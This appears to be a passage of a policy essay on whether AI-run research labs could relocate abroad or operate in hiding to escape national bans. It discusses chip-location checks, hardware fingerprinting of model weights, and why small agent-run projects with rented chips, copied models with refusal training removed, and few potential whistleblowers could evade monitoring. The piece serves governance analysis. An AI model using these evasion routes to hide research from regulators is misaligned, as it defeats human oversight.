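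A frontier laboratory's equipment would reveal a move even if the laboratory had few staff. Such a laboratory has far too many chips to smuggle out unnoticed. Nvidia has built technology that can verify where a chip is, and the US government plans to use location checks. Construction and power demand would reveal a new site. Some host countries are starting to collect this information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

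An AI-run project that rents 1,000 chips is much harder to spot, because to the authorities it looks like any other customer of the data centre. The checks in the November rule are designed to find owners from embargoed countries, so a new company with five American or French shareholders would pass them. The provider knows the chips are busy but may not know what they are computing.

Investigators can sometimes learn about a training run from the finished model. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* describes a study by Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training, a program fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. The researchers recovered traces of these numbers from published weights and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them.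 The method identified the correct chips for each of 24 models whose developers had announced which chips they used.

The researchers then examined recent Chinese models and found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six of them, from four companies. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell these chips to China. The researchers estimate that two of the models each needed thousands of the chips for two to three months. The first of the six came out in April 2026, months before the study. The result identifies the type of chip, but not where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since Chinese companies could legally rent them abroad at the time. The method also works only on weights that investigators can obtain, and a laboratory in hiding would have no reason to publish its own.

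## Do the historical cases still tell us what to expect?

A laboratory may have little reason to leave even if no government can stop it from leaving. This matters for the argument that AI will increase research flight, because past cases understate future flight only to the extent that scientists' refusal to move limited flight in those cases.

Suppose a government withdraws public money from 100 projects. Eighty get private money at home and stay. The other twenty would move abroad, but the scientists on fifteen of them refuse, so five projects leave. If agents replaced the scientists, all twenty could leave, four times as many but still a minority.

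Now suppose the government bans the research instead. All 100 projects would have to go abroad to continue, and 25 would do so if scientists refused to move as often as before. A prediction of five departures, based on the earlier case, would be far too low even with no AI involved. If the projects were run by AI and only one in ten could find the chips it needed abroad, ten would leave, fewer than the 25 human-staffed ones. These numbers are invented, but they show that the number of projects that left in the past is a poor guide unless we know what limited it.

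### Was there really so little flight?

The broadest published defence of the first premise is *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys such a cluster, the innovation typically doesn't move to another country. Its main example is nuclear power. American regulation made new plants uneconomical, and this seems to have slowed reactor research worldwide. Countries that still build plants use designs from before 1970, and an experimental molten-salt reactor in China is smaller than the 1960s American reactor it was based on. During the COVID pandemic, Russia and China relaxed some rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. The essay attributes this to the West still having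 the best medical research.

These examples are useful because they concern whole fields, not just where scientists work. But most of them come from a collection of technologies that people successfully resisted, so they can't show how often restrictions fail. In some cases, researchers also had nowhere to go. The one researcher known to have genetically modified humans worked in China, and the Chinese authorities arrested him. A nuclear reactor designer who left the United States would have lost the American customers, whereas an AI company can serve a model over the internet from almost anywhere. On the forum LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, one reader replied that strict rules would win less support than they did for nuclear power, because a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years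 later. Those quick returns might also make other countries keener to host the work.

The first premise therefore seems right about emigration, but Bitcoin mining and Chinese companies' offshore training show that computation moves more readily. AI Impacts also gives little support to the second premise. It attributes the lack of movement to the conditions an innovative place needs, such as available capital, the rule of law, an educated population and the prospect of profit. Without these, a laboratory might not thrive even if all its scientists were happy to move.

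### What else could have kept research at home?

AI researchers may be more willing to emigrate than most scientists. *Skilled and Mobile*, a summary of a survey of their immigration preferences, notes that earlier studies found AI talent to be global and highly mobile. In the survey, 69% of researchers in the United States thought visa and immigration problems impeded good AI research there. CSET's *Immigration Policies an Ongoing Concern to AI Researchers* reports that at least two thirds would consider moving for better conditions. Considering a move takes little commitment, as the surveys of American scientists since 2025 showed. But if AI researchers are more mobile, replacing them with agents removes a smaller obstacle to relocation than it would in other fields.

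Scientists' reluctance to move also depends on what they would give up. Scientific American describes a particle physicist who moved to France after the American funding cuts, under a scheme that offered stable posts and generous funding. He might have stayed if the United States had kept up its funding, and observers could easily have mistaken his reason for attachment to home.

The table compares reluctance with six rival explanations. The ratings are judgements based on the historical cases and the present state of AI, since no published work seems to compare all these explanations. The frontier laboratory is one where agents do much of the research.

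| What could keep research in place | Human-staffed laboratory | Frontier AI laboratory | Small AI-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists refuse to move | Yes | Less as agents take over | Only if particular people must go |
| Money or permission at home | Yes, for stem cells | Yes, except under a ban | Yes, except under a ban |
| A restriction milder than a ban | Often | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
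| Equipment and suppliers | Somewhat | Strongly | Hardly, while it can rent |
| Professional norms and reputation | Probably | Somewhat | Weakly |
| Access to markets | Companies more than universities | Strongly | Hardly |
| States' power to hold inputs | Seldom used | Strongly in the US, less elsewhere | Weakly |

Professional norms are hard to measure. AI Impacts reports that no law explicitly forbids geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), but that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists past efforts to get scientists to avoid certain research among the topics that still need study.

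Developers could give agents something like a norm by training them to refuse forbidden research. But Scher (2026) warns in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that such methods are not yet robust. Someone who trains the refusal out of one copy of a model can duplicate the result as often as they like, whereas a laboratory has to persuade reluctant scientists one at a time.

Access to markets matters most to companies with large bills. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act can apply to a provider anywhere in the world if its system affects the European market. A frontier company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing can't easily give up a market that large, but five people who rent 1,000 chips may have no customers to lose. Such laws also mostly govern products. A government that wanted to use them to restrain research would have to bar any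 model that came out of forbidden research, wherever the research took place.

Abiri goes further and claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, partly because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That may be true of licensing or liability rules, but a ban can leave nothing to invest in, however clear it is.

### Why the old cases may mislead

The best reason to distrust the old cases comes from AI Impacts' own point that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because other countries can copy the designs and skills once a technology exists. In the past, foreigners could copy a reactor but not the team that designed it. A model that can do research is itself a technology, and anyone with the weights can copy it. This implies that a government trying to keep AI-run research at home would face the harder problem of preventing spread, though the essay doesn't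 draw that conclusion.

Copying the agents would also move the tacit skill, or at least the part that they have learned. Most of the experienced staff refused to follow their agencies to Kansas City, but a thousand copied agents would keep everything they knew and have no family reasons to stay behind.

The owners could also stay at home. Inference Magazine argues that wherever firms can choose their jurisdiction freely, states compete for them in a race to the bottom, as they have over company registration and tax. If AI-run research could move as easily as a registered address, some governments might loosen their rules to attract it. The historical cases would then understate the number of havens as well as the number of laboratories that want to use them.

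AI Impacts accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely and that software is easy to send, but replies that a government can base its law on where researchers live as well as on where the research happens. American prosecutors tried Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, although he had moved himself and his business to the Bahamas. This is a good answer to owners who stay at home, provided that the law covers what residents do abroad. British copyright law, for example, does not. A law about residents also can't stop people who never lived in the country from expanding research elsewhere.

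### Why they may still hold

An older forum post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, compares AI with nuclear power. A comment on it argues that the effectiveness of regulation would depend mainly on the hardware needed to build human-level AI. If anyone could build it in their living room on a ten-year-old laptop, it would be hard to regulate, as strong encryption has been. If it took specialised hardware that only very large companies could afford, regulation could be as effective as it was against new reactors.

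The evidence falls between these extremes. According to a study Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. That is far too little equipment for a government to find reliably. But people in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at scale, and researchers can only identify those ideas by running larger experiments. A small group abroad could therefore discover plenty of ideas without being able to tell which would improve a frontier model.

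Compute may also explain more of the recent progress than agents do. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. If the objection is right, an AI-run laboratory that moved without its chips would lose most of what had made it fast.

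*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that only a few countries have the compute, energy and technical talent to develop frontier systems. American law may also apply to some data centres elsewhere, because US companies operate them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, suggests that this jurisdiction could be Washington's most far-reaching means of influencing foreign AI development after export controls on chips. The US government would probably have to negotiate its claims of jurisdiction with host countries, so this approach would work best where the host already agreed with the restriction.

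Unlike scientists' reluctance, which worked without anybody deciding to use it, the export controls that Redwood Research describes restrain a laboratory only if the government enforces them. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described American technology policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing controls on chips and compute, with something in between more likely than either. The restraint on a frontier laboratory may therefore be as strong as before but less predictable.

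Scientists' reluctance to move never prevented offshoring like Alibaba's and ByteDance's, so automation makes little difference in those cases. Automation matters most where people would otherwise have had to move and the project is small enough that chips are available for it in the new location.

### A laboratory that needs both

Frontier laboratories in late 2026 depend on both scientists and compute. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no AI system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. According to Scher, most AI research will probably need both human experts and compute until models become capable enough, and only compute after that. He is concerned with how inspectors could detect secret research, but this shift would also affect how easily a laboratory can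 move.

Suppose a laboratory has a 40% chance of persuading enough scientists to go abroad and a 30% chance of finding enough compute there. If it needed only the scientists, it could leave with a probability of 40%, and if it needed only the compute, 30%. If it needs both, and the two are independent, the probability is

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12,

or 12%. A partly automated laboratory may therefore be less mobile than either a traditional one or a fully automated one.

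This makes the recent record less reassuring. Since 2023, AI companies have warned that they might leave and then stayed, but they needed both inputs and faced fairly mild rules. Their behaviour doesn't show what a company would do if it no longer needed most of its scientists and faced a ban.

The end of this middle period is hard to predict. According to Hyperdimensional, Anthropic's amended share filing said the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. But faster progress doesn't mean the scientists have become dispensable. Sarma and colleagues note that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated or how much improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, so outsiders might not notice the change until later.

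The end of the period would not necessarily make laboratories more mobile either. If the compute needed at the frontier kept growing, the chance of finding enough compute abroad might fall from 30% to 10%. A laboratory that no longer needed its scientists would then be slightly less likely to leave than one that needs both scientists and compute today.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop AI development before AI can automate AI research. They argue that after that point authorities would have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which is more invasive. IFP instead proposes limits that begin only once automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk. This avoids restricting research that turns out to be harmless, but a laboratory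 might cross the threshold at about the time its scientists no longer keep it from relocating. IFP does want the government to prepare in advance, including by developing technology to verify what chips are doing. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people, so regulators would have at least one advantage once research is automated.

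### Which case fits which restriction?

The American stem-cell policy is still a good guide to the effects of a limit on public funding. Such a limit would barely affect frontier companies, which are privately funded. It would affect university researchers, but they could look for other funding, as the stem-cell scientists did. Agents would make it easier for these researchers to leave but wouldn't give them much more reason to do so.

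IFP's version of "pacing" is stricter than a funding limit but has a similar advantage. Under it, companies would shift chips and staff from the riskiest automated research to serving customers, building new applications or making AI safer. The chips could keep earning money at home, so companies would have less reason to move them than Chinese Bitcoin miners had to move their machines.

A national ban on automated AI research has no close historical match. Legal limits on embryonic stem-cell research seem to have reduced it in the countries that imposed them, but the figures don't show where it went. The Bitcoin ban is a reasonable guide for small projects. Some would move abroad, and others would continue in secret. For a frontier laboratory, the closest comparison is probably other export-controlled goods, because the outcome would depend on whether the government allowed the chips to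 leave the country.

Under a national ban, growth elsewhere would probably matter more than relocation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the current gap at six to seven months, but argues that Chinese companies keep up partly by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and by adopting methods that American companies have already shown to work. Without this help, the article estimates, they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the article concludes that the United States could regulate alone more safely than many people think.

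This is an important difference from Bitcoin, where the Chinese ban made mining more profitable for everyone else. But ChinaTalk considers slower development and delayed releases, which are milder than a complete ban. Under a ban, Chinese companies could still learn from models already released, and if it lasted long enough they would overtake American companies. Customers might help them do so, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that severe restrictions on access would push demand to providers outside Western rules. ChinaTalk, however, doubts that the revenue American companies lost would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

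An agreement among the states that hold most compute would leave far fewer places for AI-run research to relocate. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. A hidden project with 1,000 chips would have about 60 times that limit. The coalition would also deny chips to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions on them.

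Under a global pause, laboratories that wanted to continue would mostly have to hide, so evidence about relocation is not much use. AI Impacts says, encouragingly, that most of its evidence concerns global pauses of about fifty years, but it also mentions that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against them. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge for an agreement to pause. Whistleblowers are among the best ways to find these centres, but a project run mainly by AI agents has few people who could become whistleblowers.

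The limit of 16 chips would also become less effective over time if methods kept improving. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, work that needs 1,000 chips today would need only 16 in

ln(1,000 ÷ 16) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 3.8 years.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. AI Impacts expects progress in methods to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. His guess is based on how people and companies respond to prison, stigma and financial risk. These don't deter AI agents, so a few willing owners with hidden chips could use agents to do far more research than they could do themselves.
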